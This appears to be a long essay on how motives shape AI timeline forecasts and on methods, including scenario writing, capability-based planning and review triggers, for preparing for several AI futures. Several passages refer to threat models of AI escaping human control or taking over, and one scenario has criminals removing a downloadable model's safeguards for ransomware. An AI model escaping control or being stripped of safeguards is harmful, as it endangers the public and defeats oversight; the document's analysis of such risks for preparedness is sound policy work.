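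In *John F. Kennedy and the Missile Gap* (2004), the historian Christopher Preble argues that Kennedy owed his election largely to fears of a missile gap, and that his administration then kept the myth alive to justify a military build-up. Within months of taking office, Kennedy had won two extra defence appropriations, which together raised the defence budget by more than 15%. His defence secretary, Robert McNamara, had told reporters in February 1961 that he saw no missile gap, so the administration kept asking for money after its main public justification had weakened. It also had other reasons, including the crisis over Berlin that summer.

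In a recording played at the JFK Library's *50th Anniversary of the Missile Gap Controversy*, McNamara blames the myth on "emotionally guided but nonetheless patriotic individuals in the Pentagon". Kennedy then jokes that he had helped spread it. The case is a better example of motivated reasoning than of the lie Taylor described, because some people produced a range of estimates under real uncertainty and others used the end that suited them.

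### The charge against long timelines

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has argued for two decades that advanced AI could kill everyone, made the opposite charge in 2025 against Open Philanthropy, for years one of the largest funders of AI safety work. He argued that before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, the organisation had promoted the view that powerful AI was probably more than 30 years away and had less than a 10% chance of ruining the world. He thought this view had guided its funding, and asked whether anyone who disagreed had been allowed to control substantial amounts of it.

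Yudkowsky's main example was a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, which gave a median estimate of 2050 for the arrival of "transformative AI". She defined this as software that could make the world economy grow ten times as fast as it does now, or 20% to 30% a year. He had told her at the time that nobody knew the date and that her premises were false, but that if he had to say which way she was wrong, her timelines were too long. He also pointed to a contest in which Open Philanthropy paid people to challenge its views on AI. By his account, all the prize money went to entries arguing for longer timelines or lower risk.

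People who knew the organisation replied that its staff had never agreed on such a view. Many had expected powerful AI within 30 years and put the risk above 10%. One insider estimated that most of the AI safety funding was aimed at futures where powerful AI came sooner and posed more risk than Yudkowsky's description suggested, partly because staff thought those futures were easier to influence. This is an example of Cotton-Barratt's argument, so a funder's published median may be a poor guide to its grants. Cotra had also moved her median to 2040 in August 2022, a few months before ChatGPT was released.

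Open Philanthropy was also suspected of holding back a later report on how quickly AI might improve itself until ChatGPT made the subject respectable. Someone who helped build the report's model said that the basic version existed by December 2021, that the following year was spent on new features and feedback, and that the report was nearly final before ChatGPT appeared.

The forecasters whom Open Philanthropy supposedly wanted to hear from were also more sceptical than its own staff. Cotra's report had predicted that companies would spend $1 billion on training a single AI system by 2025. In 2022, superforecasters expected the most expensive training run to cost $35 million in 2024 and only $300 million by 2050. If they had been trying to please a funder with Cotra's views, they should have given much higher figures. Yudkowsky suggested that they might have sensed that the funder preferred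 disagreement that favoured longer timelines. That is possible, but his explanation would now fit almost any forecast they might have made.

One participant recalled a private talk in 2018 at which people close to Open Philanthropy took short timelines seriously but asked listeners to keep this confidential, because they worried that the news would attract others to AI without making them careful. If this account is right, the public heard longer timelines than some insiders believed, but the reason was a fear of speeding up AI, not a wish to avoid funding work on it. Because of this secrecy, outsiders can't compare what people said with what they thought, which is also the problem in Taylor's case.

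A researcher could settle much of the dispute from records. The grants are public, so the researcher could classify each one by when it would be useful, but would need internal emails to learn why the staff approved them.

### Who gains from predictions of powerful AI

A more common accusation is that AI companies benefit when people believe AGI is near. A company that may soon automate most office work looks more valuable than one that sells a good writing assistant. The AI Now Institute, which studies AI's effects on society, argues that talk of AGI also gives governments an excuse to do nothing about the AI systems people already use, as if no one controlled the race to build AGI. Wennerberg reports that the technology critic Paris Marx has called stories of an AI apocalypse a "science fictional storyline" that hypes the companies' products and plays down more ordinary harms.

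In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, Marcus makes a related charge without questioning anyone's sincerity. He thinks warnings of imminent AGI have mostly made AI companies more powerful, because of promises the companies haven't yet kept. His claim is about effects, so it could be true even if everyone who gave the warnings opposed the companies.

Motives needn't be financial either. Wennerberg presumes that safety researchers sincerely believe what they write, but suspects they also enjoy it, because imagining oneself in a final battle against machines is exciting. He may be right about some of them, though it would be very difficult to test.

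The commercial explanation fits Amodei, whose company raises money partly on expectations about future AI, better than Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI and whose group now wants AI companies to pause. Early dates also help people who want neither investment nor a pause. A Lawfare review of Aschenbrenner's essay *Situational Awareness* warned that if superintelligence seems only a few years away, national security agencies "can justify nearly anything". The review mentioned nationalising AI laboratories, restricting foreign researchers and banning some large models. AI companies would not want some of these measures. A forecast that AGI is near therefore helps a company seeking investors, a campaigner seeking a pause and a general seeking control, and their motives don't show when AGI will arrive.

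### The reception of GPT-5

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, and many users found it disappointing. Two days later David Sacks, a technology investor who was then President Trump's adviser on AI, wrote on X that "Doomer narratives were wrong". In the post, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025), he argued that people had expected one leading AI system to improve itself rapidly and leave the rest behind. Instead, he wrote, five American companies were competing closely, their systems were specialising, and people still had to set the goals and check the results. He called predictions of mass job loss "as overhyped as AGI itself".

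Sacks's evidence was about whether one company was pulling ahead in 2025, so it couldn't refute *AI 2027*, where the rapid self-improvement happens in 2027. He acknowledged that the situation could change. Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, was less careful that month and wrote that the idea of imminent AGI had been harmful and was now "effectively proven wrong".

Transformer's *GPT-5's botched launch has serious consequences* predicted that policymakers would pick up the story of a slowdown and feel less urgency about preparing for transformative AI. Sacks opposed strict regulation and thought the prediction of a rapid take-off had failed, but he didn't connect the two in his post. He didn't name GPT-5 or discuss AI regulation there, although he warned that governments and companies could combine to censor people. The post therefore doesn't show that the White House used GPT-5's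 reception to argue against regulation.

### The policy proposals in AI 2040

*AI 2040*, the AI Futures Project's later scenario, describes a world that slows AI development. In *Superintelligence soon*, James Pethokoukis (2026) argued that even readers who accept the scenario's technology should doubt its economics, and this made him wonder about the policies it helps to promote. He proposed that readers can reasonably treat a whole scenario as absurd if one of its key premises is plainly absurd, by analogy with the legal idea that a jury may disregard a witness who has lied about one important fact.

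This is nearly right as a rule about probability, since a story with a false premise won't come true as written. But a policy may depend on only some of the story's premises. If *AI 2040* is wrong about how fast the economy would grow but right that AI systems could soon take over AI research and escape control, its readers still have a reason to slow AI development. If the proposed slowdown is affordable only because of that growth, the objection to the growth forecast is serious. A critic therefore has to show which recommendation depends on the false premise.

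Lifland and colleagues, who wrote the scenario, explain in AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* why they discount objections based on how economies normally behave. They expect AI to begin improving itself within two to ten years, in a loop that ends with systems so capable that today's calculations about what AI can't do no longer matter. They also give more immediate reasons for a pause, which don't depend on economic growth in the 2030s. They argue that companies aren't on track to make a Superhuman AI Researcher share human goals, that using a misaligned one to build its successors would be extremely dangerous, and that China could probably steal the method for training it.

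Their first argument is hard to answer with evidence, though, because someone who expects AI to make every ordinary limit irrelevant can dismiss any calculation that relies on one. Economists could fairly ask them which limits would still apply, such as the time it takes to build a power station.

Pethokoukis has prior commitments too. He writes a newsletter called *Faster, Please!* for readers he addresses as pro-growth, who are unlikely to welcome a slowdown. His commitments are no more a reason to reject his objection than the authors' fear of AI is a reason to reject their scenario.

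### What a motive can show

Almost every side in debates about AI can be accused of having a motive for its forecasts. AI companies may exaggerate AI's power to attract investors, or play down its dangers to avoid regulation. Safety organisations may exaggerate the risk to attract donations, and officials may minimise it because they want economic growth. Since people can have motives for opposite claims, pointing to a motive doesn't explain a forecast unless separate evidence shows that the motive affected it. Even then, the forecast might be right. One person who doubted AI's practical importance in 2019 concluded six years later that its boosters had been right about the direction, whatever their incentives.

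A forecaster's motives still matter to someone who can't assess the technical arguments herself. Suppose the director thinks there is a 30% chance that AGI is near. She also thinks there is a 90% chance that an AI company would announce that AGI is near if it were, and an 80% chance if it weren't. The company's announcement should raise her estimate only to about 33%. If the chances of an independent group making the same announcement were 60% and 15%, its announcement should raise her estimate from 30% to about 63%.

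The company's bias is therefore a reason to pay little attention to its announcement, but not a reason to believe that AGI is far away. In this example, the announcement still raises her estimate slightly. She should be more interested if the company says something that hurts its own interests. Under the same assumptions, the company would stay silent 10% of the time if AGI were near and 20% of the time if it weren't, so its silence should lower her estimate to about 18%.

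### Conclusions that hold on any date

People may also keep the same recommendation however forecasts change because it is a good one on any plausible date. The leader of PauseAI US, which campaigns to halt development of the most advanced AI, argues that a strong proposal shouldn't depend on small changes in timelines. In her view, the danger had been too high and too close for at least two years, which was reason enough to act. She has seen people abandon projects that would have worked best in 2029 for worse ones they could finish sooner, as though nothing they did after the median date in their forecasts would count.

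That last one is a real mistake, because under the invented distribution, a project that pays off in 2030 still has a 46% chance of doing so before AGI arrives, even though the median is 2029. But someone who disagreed with her pointed out that better timelines can help convince governments, where most people don't yet expect transformative AI within a decade.

The case for a pause also depends on dates more than she suggests. If dangerous AI were certainly 80 years away, a pause today would deprive people of useful medicines and software long before it prevented any harm. She relies on the danger being close, even if she doesn't need to know whether it will come in 2028 or 2033. A recommendation that doesn't change between those years may well be robust, but if its supporter would keep it under any forecast, including an 80-year one, it probably rests on something other than the forecast,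 such as the belief, legitimate in itself, that people shouldn't build such machines at all.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has said in advance which changes in a forecast should affect people's plans. He thinks that a median of 15 years instead of 6 makes little difference to what people should do, but that raising the chance of fully automated AI research within three years from 20% to 50% should change their strategy.

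### Does the recommendation move with the date?

If a recommendation should depend on a forecast date but stays the same when that date changes, the date is probably not the reason for it. AI forecasts provide a way to test this, because many of them moved to later dates during 2025 and to earlier ones during 2026. In January 2026 Malcolm Murray, a writer of the International AI Safety Report, said that many people had lengthened their timelines over the previous year, according to HotNews.ro. By November the AI Futures Project expected a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027.

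Kokotajlo was still worried about AI when his forecast dates were later, and he was among the people who explained why in interviews for MIT Technology Review in December 2025, which Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred* introduces. In July 2026, after his dates had begun to move earlier, his group published *AI 2040*, which proposed a slowdown. By August it had also published a post about domestic regulation, according to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026). In November it called a pause or a substantial slowdown "incredibly urgent". People who think AI is dangerous whenever it comes can reasonably stay worried when their dates move later and feel more urgency when they move earlier. But the November forecast can't be why the group wants a slowdown, since it had already proposed one in July.

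The evidence of a change is clearer for Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher. In 2023 he wrote that a global, enforced pause could reduce the risk significantly, but that it would have other large downsides and seemed unlikely without much clearer evidence of danger. *Quickly, There's No Time* reports that in November 2026 he predicted that AI systems could take over within six to twelve months, and called for a pause until alignment and security were much better. He thought events had by then provided the clearer evidence that he had said a pause would probably need.

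David Sacks's position barely changed when AI timelines shortened in 2026. In January, while timelines were still long, he warned that pessimism could cost America the AI race (Fortune, 2026). In August, after they had shortened, he complained that Anthropic's Dario Amodei wanted a "DMV for AI", a reference to the American offices that issue driving licences (Kahn, 2026). Perhaps no forecast could change his conclusion, or perhaps his main concern is competition with China, in which case an earlier date could make winning more important and give him no reason to soften. To find out, someone would have to ask him what AI would need to do before he supported licensing.

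The rest of the administration was less consistent. Trump had revoked President Biden's rules on safety testing on the first day of his second term. Then Anthropic showed that a new system, Claude Mythos, was very good at finding ways to break into computers. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* reports that the White House opposed the company's plan to extend access from about 50 companies to 120. Officials who had seemed committed to fewer restrictions changed their minds about at least one system because of what it could already do, not because someone had revised a forecast date.

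Marcus has the longest timelines of these people. He still thinks society should work much harder on AI safety, because even 10 or 20 years is "not a lot". Anyone who assumes that sceptics of early AGI oppose preparation would not expect this combination, which makes it less likely that he chose either his forecast or his recommendation to suit the other.

### Equal standards and earlier documents

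A second check is whether someone judges forecasts that support their view by the same rules as forecasts that don't. The anonymous critic internetofbugs, in *Doomer-Described Artificial SuperIntelligence is an Anti-Science Pseudo-Religion*, complains that when a date in *AI 2027* is missed, the forecasters move it and insist that they are still right. That complaint was fair in 2025, while the dates kept moving later. It is weaker now that the forecasters have moved their dates earlier and published a list of possible reasons why their model had been wrong. A critic who counts *AI 2027*'s missed dates should also count Marcus's 2022 essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* as a miss, since AI has improved enormously since then. If Marcus's defenders may say that he was writing about reliability rather than all progress, defenders of *AI 2027* may say that events are late but on course.

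People who expect AI soon can be selective too. *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, from the website for a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, uses changes in the Metaculus median for general AI to show that progress keeps surprising forecasters. The median moved from 2049 in 2021 to 2037 in 2022 and 2033 in 2023. In June 2026, it was still 2033. The page correctly distinguishes not knowing when AI will arrive from knowing that it is far away, but a reader who saw only the figures for 2021 to 2023 would expect the date to keep moving several years earlier each year.

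Documents that predate a forecast can show whether a policy position came first. Three days after taking office in January 2025, Trump signed an order on removing barriers to American leadership in AI, more than six months before GPT-5 came out. So GPT-5's reception can't have prompted the administration's preference for light regulation, even if it made some officials more comfortable with it. PauseAI was likewise asking for a pause long before November 2026. A forecast didn't create either policy, but that doesn't tell us whether either was a good idea.

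The director could make her reasoning easier to check by writing her conditions into this year's request. For example, she could name a forecast and state that she will halve the retraining programme if its probability of mass layoffs by the end of 2029 falls below 10%. Kunda described evidence that people reason more carefully when they expect to justify their judgments to others. The finance officer could also write down the probability at which he would approve the money, before either of them looks at the new figures.

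## Methods of planning for several AI futures

A planner who accepts that AGI could arrive in two years or in thirty still has to decide how much work to do for each case. Some people who work on AI risk think they should prepare mainly for an early arrival, even if a later one is more likely. Others think this neglects slower projects that would do a lot of good if AGI took longer.

### The case for concentrating on early AGI

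Cotton-Barratt gives one reason to concentrate on early deadlines. If AGI arrives in 2045, people will have had two decades to prepare and will know far more about the AI systems involved than anyone does now. They can deal with that future when it is closer, but preparations for AGI in 2028 have to be made soon.

One proponent of preparing for early AGI, who gives a 25% chance that AI will fully automate AI research within two and a half years, offers further reasons. If AGI comes soon, the world will have changed less, so people can plan around companies and laws they already know. An early arrival is probably also more dangerous, so reducing the danger is more valuable. Work aimed at early dates tends to remain useful if AGI comes late, while work aimed at late dates often helps less if it comes early.

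Sarma and colleagues describe a related argument for preparing early. If a government prepares in the 2020s and AI arrives in 2050, it has paid early for technical staff and testing facilities that are useful anyway. If it hasn't prepared and AI arrives in the early 2030s, it could face dangerous systems without safeguards. They also describe objections to this argument. The money has other uses, and hasty regulation can favour large companies and discourage research, though nobody can measure how many inventions are lost as a result. A planner could also use a possible catastrophe to justify almost any precaution.

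### Toby Ord's case for spreading effort

Toby Ord, who argues for broad timelines, gives 2038 as his median date for AI that doubles the rate of scientific progress and could take over the world if misaligned. His 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years away. He compares an official who picks a convenient date to a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't. Waiting for certainty is no better, since the uncertainty will probably last until AI is already changing the world.

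Ord thinks governments, academics and civil society should do more to prepare for an early arrival. But he suspects that people who already specialise in AI risk may be planning too heavily around early dates, though he doesn't know everything they are working on. They may undervalue projects that take years to produce results, such as founding a research field or training students.

His own example is a book, which he thinks takes about five years to plan, publish and have an effect. He puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at one in five, so the book keeps about 80% of the value it would otherwise have. For someone who puts that chance at 70%, it keeps only 30%. The advice to start slow projects therefore depends quite strongly on when people expect transformative AI, even if they consider a wide range of dates plausible.

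If AGI arrives later, today's plans may also not suit the conditions at that time. By 2035, the United States will have held at least one presidential election after 2028, different companies may lead in AI, and unemployment caused by AI may have changed what voters will accept. Ord therefore advises people not to rely too much on whoever is in power now, and to avoid claims that would discredit them if AGI took longer.

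Another critic accepted Ord's broad distribution but denied that specialists were preparing well for early AGI. This critic thought that too many of them do research that would take years to become useful, and too few try to delay AI so that there is time to use that research. Reports on problems other than alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) rarely explain how anyone would solve those problems if AI arrived soon.

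### Dividing ten people between two dates

Suppose the director of the employment office has ten people to prepare for AI layoffs. She thinks there is a 30% chance that the layoffs will come early, by 2029, and a 70% chance that they will come later. Each extra person on a plan achieves less than the one before, so it takes four times as many people to achieve twice as much. If *n* people work on the early plan and the rest on the later one, the expected benefit is

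0.3 × *k* × √*n* + 0.7 × √(10 − *n*)

where *k* is how much more the early work is worth if it turns out to be needed. It might be worth twice as much because nobody else would have had time to do it.

Some of the work on one plan may also help with the other. In the last two rows of the table, each person on one plan also counts as half a person on the other.

| Assumptions | People on early plan | People on later plan |
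|---|---|---|
| Early work worth the same (*k* = 1), no carry-over | 2 | 8 |
| Early work worth double (*k* = 2), no carry-over | 4 | 6 |
| Early work worth double, half of it also helps later | 10 | 0 |
| Early work worth double, half of each plan's work helps the other | 3 | 7 |

Her probabilities are the same in every row, but the best number of people to put on the early plan varies from two to ten, so the match in the last row is a coincidence. The number is highest when work on the early plan would still help if AGI came late, but work on the late plan wouldn't help if AGI came early. This is roughly what the proponent of early dates believes. So two people could agree completely about when AGI will arrive and still disagree about how to divide their effort.

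The split also depends on diminishing returns. If the tenth person achieved as much as the first, and nothing carried over, the director should put all ten on the later plan even if early work were worth double, because 0.7 is more than 0.3 × 2.

A planner can at least investigate how much of the work done to prepare for one AI future would be useful in another. Caseworkers who can handle a surge of claims will be useful in 2028 or 2038. A course that teaches clerks to supervise this year's AI software may be out of date by 2030.

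### A set of contrasting scenarios

The director also has to prepare for futures other than AI layoffs. If she has read only one vivid scenario, she could read several others that differ from it in important ways. *The future of AI*, published in July 2025 by the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, contains five scenarios.

The scenarios differ mainly in whether AI that automates AI research brings rapid progress or progress levels off, and in whether one organisation or country dominates or several compete. These differences, combined with other factors, produce five scenarios, from a plateau to an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself. Each scenario has explicit assumptions and splits into two endings. A policymaker can test a proposed policy against all ten endings to find those in which it fails.

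In the plateau story, AI companies run short of good training data and investors become reluctant to pay for more data centres. A trade war makes an American recession very likely. The leading company then gambles on one enormous training run. In one ending, the results are disappointing, AI shares collapse, and people use cheaper, more modest AI tools. In the other, the run succeeds, and a rival soon releases a similar system that anyone can download. A group removes the safeguards, and criminals use the system to attack companies and local governments with ransomware.

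This story combines slow progress, a recession and cyberattacks on public bodies, which resemble the three futures the director gave less weight after reading about the layoffs. It might lead her to reconsider the backup system for benefit payments, though the story is not evidence that an attack has become more likely.

Like any set of scenarios, this one has gaps. It leaves out a future in which AI causes no major disruption, which the Centre for Future Generations considers unlikely because even wider use of existing systems could change work and culture. That may be right, but a reader could mistake the five stories for a complete list, as people did with the shortened diagram of car faults. A reader who works through all ten endings in detail may also start to find too many of them likely, as the experts in Tetlock's exercises did.

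The UK government also uses this method. In June 2026 the Government Office for Science (GO-Science) published *AI Scenarios 2030*, which replaces an earlier set and combines six uncertainties into five scenarios. The scenarios leave out any response by the UK government, so that officials can add a policy and ask what would change. GO-Science warns that the real future will include elements of each scenario. Because the scenarios overlap, any probabilities assigned to them need not add up to 100%.

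### Testing one policy inside a story

A policy can pass a quick check against five futures because it is too vague to fail in any of them. AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* recommends that people proposing a policy write a plausible story in which the policy improves the world. After each event, they ask what happens next and whether anyone in the story could do better by acting differently. They then change an assumption, for example by supposing an AI company's chief executive secretly wants to be a dictator, and check whether the policy still works.

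The AI Futures Project concludes, for example, that retraining is a bad response to AGI that can do all office work. Retraining programmes seem a natural response because people who lost their jobs to earlier technologies often found new ones. But if AI can do all office work, displaced workers have to move into manual jobs, or jobs in which customers want a human. Anyone writing a story about this future has to say how many of these jobs there are and how soon robots will take over the manual ones.

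If AI replaces clerks but not nurses or electricians, the director's programme may work well. If it replaces nearly everyone within a few years, she might do better to spend the money on paying benefits quickly. Writing the story would help her see which of these futures her programme depends on, but not which is more likely.

The method can also expose contradictions between parts of a plan. While the AI Futures Project was writing a scenario in which the United States and China agree to pause AI development, its staff realised that neither country could reliably check whether the other was complying, because much of the technology for doing so didn't exist. They added a crash programme to develop it earlier in the story. They report that this also changed their real priorities.

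The AI Futures Project describes several drawbacks of writing scenarios. A story takes longer to read than a list of principles, and it doesn't show which parts its writers are confident about. Writers can also become surer of their views while still skipping the parts that confuse them. The group thinks the biggest risk may be becoming too attached to one scenario, partly because of the simulation heuristic, people's tendency to judge events as more likely when they are easy to imagine. It therefore recommends policies that would also work in other plausible futures. A reader objected that leaders don't always follow their countries' interests. A treaty could pass a test that assumes they do, and an insulted president could still abandon it.

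AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* applies the method on a large scale. The 90-page scenario came out on 9 July 2026, according to Hamamoto's *What Is AI 2040?* It presents its main course of events, Plan A, as a recommendation, not a prediction. In Plan A, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence until 2040. The project believes it would otherwise arrive in 2030. Even with limits on AI and robots, the world economy grows about 200-fold during the 2030s, or roughly 70% a year, and a "Citizen's Dividend" shares out the gains.

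The document also describes Plans B, C, D and S and gives odds for them. Comparing plans like these can show what each policy needs to work. In Plan A, AI development continues under limits, so a secret project with 100,000 AI chips might gain little over the official projects. Under a complete shutdown, as in Plan S, the same project could put one country far ahead. A shutdown might therefore need stricter inspections than a slowdown, even though it sounds simpler.

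One reader praised the scenario's detail but noticed that it never considers a US government takeover of the AI companies. The reader thought a takeover would appeal to politicians in an election where voters disliked those companies. The method is limited because a story tests a policy only against the problems its writers think of. The same limit applies to the scenario's economics, which Pethokoukis disputes, since a plan that depends on 70% growth hasn't been tested against 3% growth.

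### Planning by ability

Both methods can leave a planner with more futures than she can prepare for. In capability-based planning, planners address this by identifying the abilities that many different crises would require. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) applied this method to four dangers: AI that escapes human control, people who use AI to seize power, AI-assisted biological attacks, and AI-assisted cyberattacks.

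The team began by collecting scenarios. For each danger, they chose three yes-or-no questions. For cyberattacks, these were whether someone intended the harm, whether only a few people had the AI system, and whether the system acted without human approval. The answers can combine in eight ways, and the team looked for a scenario to fit each combination. This is meant to prevent a lopsided collection like the one the US government used for an earlier list of emergency abilities, in which 12 of the 15 scenarios were related to terrorism.

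Next, the team listed 65 abilities, each made up of an action and a target, such as cutting off an AI system that is already in use. For each ability and scenario, raters asked:

- whether the crisis would call for the ability;
- whether a competent government could improvise it in time;
- whether the response would fail without it;
- how much it would help, and how much harm its use would do.

A government can then choose a rule for ranking the abilities. A cautious government might favor those that help in many scenarios and rarely do serious harm. Another might count only those that decisively change the outcome.

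Under most rules, the abilities to mobilise institutions and to act jointly with other countries ranked near the top. But mobilising institutions was decisive in only 4% of scenarios, whereas cutting off AI systems in use was decisive in 32%, more than any other ability. Coordination seems useful in almost every scenario but not enough to end a crisis.

Some scenarios in which AI escaped human control required 12 of the 13 abilities the team rated. If all 12 are indispensable, a government with only 11 of them is still unprepared. Governments could handle cyberattacks more easily with what they already have. In 36% of the ability-scenario pairs for cyberattacks, the crisis required an ability that a government couldn't improvise, compared with 62% for loss of control.

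These results come from a pilot and could easily change. The team members did the rating themselves and covered only 13 of the 65 abilities, each at most twice. Rating all 65 against the 28 scenarios would involve 1,820 pairs and up to 9,100 judgments for one complete set. Mengesha and colleagues suggest that language models could do some of this work, but only after their ratings have been compared with experts' ratings.

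The choice of scenarios also affects the ranking. If the team added ten more cyberattack scenarios, abilities useful against cyberattacks would rise in the ranking even though the danger was the same. The number of scenarios of each kind therefore acts as a weight, so the method isn't neutral even though it leaves out probabilities.

The director could do a small version of this exercise in an afternoon. Extra caseworkers would help with AI layoffs and a recession. Good contacts at local firms would help with both of those and with slow adoption. The backup payment system would help only with a cyberattack, so it would rank last if she only counted how many futures each ability helps with. But nothing else can pay claimants while the main system is down, so it is important to ask whether a response would fail without a given ability.

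The paper's most practical suggestions require few resources and no agreement about when AGI will arrive. Governments could decide now which institution would lead the response to each kind of AI crisis, and check whether officials have working contacts at AI companies and among foreign regulators.

### Triggers that reopen a plan

A government that uses capability-based planning still needs a way to decide when to spend more. Sarma and colleagues recommend that planners decide in advance which developments would make them reconsider their plans. Their examples are AI systems that independently complete software projects lasting several weeks, and AI that automates more than half of AI research. Either would be a reason to revise plans that assume AGI is far away.

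This is part of their broader advice to use forecasts to build scenarios, not as dates to optimise around. They want governments to include early AGI among the contingencies they prepare for, just as military planners can plan for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on its probability. They also want more conditional forecasts, because an official who knows that an event has a 20% chance of happening still doesn't know whether a proposed law would reduce that chance.

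Different policies need different triggers. A government should respond to an AI system that can help design a pathogen as soon as the system exists, without waiting for a company to sell it. Governments can keep supporting research regardless of the forecasts. Help for workers can depend on observed job losses and wages, but the government must first build the capacity to deliver it.

Planners can easily overlook whether a warning sign leaves enough time to act. Suppose the director needs 18 months to hire trainers and set up courses, and large-scale layoffs follow 12 months after clerical vacancies in her region begin to fall sharply. If she starts when vacancies fall, the courses will open six months after the layoffs. She could use an earlier sign, such as insurers testing AI on claims, but some of those tests won't lead to layoffs. A cheap first step, such as signing contracts with colleges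 that she can activate later, would reduce the money wasted on false alarms.

Sarma and colleagues also warn against "trip wires" that set off a fixed response. AI has already passed professional exams and other thresholds that once seemed remarkable, and no single one of them changed policy dramatically. Thresholds are hard to specify in advance, and people may disagree about whether AI has crossed them. The trigger for automated research has this problem because there is no standard way to measure how automated research is, and AI companies hold the best data. The wide range in METR's estimate of Anthropic's progress shows how much people could disagree. A trigger that only requires officials to review the plan by a certain date would avoid some of these disputes, since they wouldn't have to agree on the response first.

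Using forecasts as the main triggers would be a mistake, partly because they can be self-fulfilling. The RAND review's example is Moore's Law, which began as an observation about computer chips and became a target that the industry organised itself to meet. Forecasters and people at AI companies also belong to overlapping social circles, so they can make the same errors. Three forecasts that shift to earlier dates in the same month may therefore be much weaker evidence than they appear.

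The review also claims that planning for harder scenarios often produces tools that work well in easier ones. It attributes this to experience and cites no study. The claim is plausible when the easier scenario needs the same tools. For example, an office that can process 10,000 claims a week can also process 3,000. But the UK's plans for a severe influenza pandemic didn't give it mass testing for Covid-19. Similarly, an office that plans only for AI to replace nearly every worker might cut its training courses, and then have nothing to offer if only a few hundred clerks lose their jobs and could still retrain.

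Language models drafted most of the review. The researchers who directed and checked it report that they had to correct outdated facts, overstated claims and references to papers that didn't exist, and say that each co-author then checked every reference. These checks are a reason to trust the citations, but they don't support general claims that have no citation.

### Use and benefit

Several governments use these methods. Besides the Office for Science's scenarios, the UK assessed all 23 of its national response capabilities in 2026 and had a red team challenge the results for the first time. This shows that officials either find the methods practical or were required to use them, but not that the country would now cope better with a crisis. Exercise Alice identified the right gaps before Covid-19, but officials did not close them.

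The evidence that these methods help is much weaker. The AI Futures Project says that writing a scenario improved its own plan, but the same people wrote the plan, judged the improvement and recommend the method. Mengesha and colleagues showed that a small team could begin to fill in their table, but did not show that a government with a completed table would respond faster. Hirt and Markman's experiments on explaining a second outcome are relevant, but they measured people's judgments rather than how they prepared.

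A fair test would need a comparison group that spent as much time planning. Researchers could randomly assign 60 employment offices to work with contrasting scenarios, to list abilities that many crises require, or to update their emergency plans as usual. A year later, all 60 would face the same surprise exercise about a crisis that none of the scenarios described. The researchers would record how many claims each office could pay in the first week and how long it took to find extra staff. They should also check the offices' budgets, because an office could do well in the exercise by cutting back on something the exercise didn't test.
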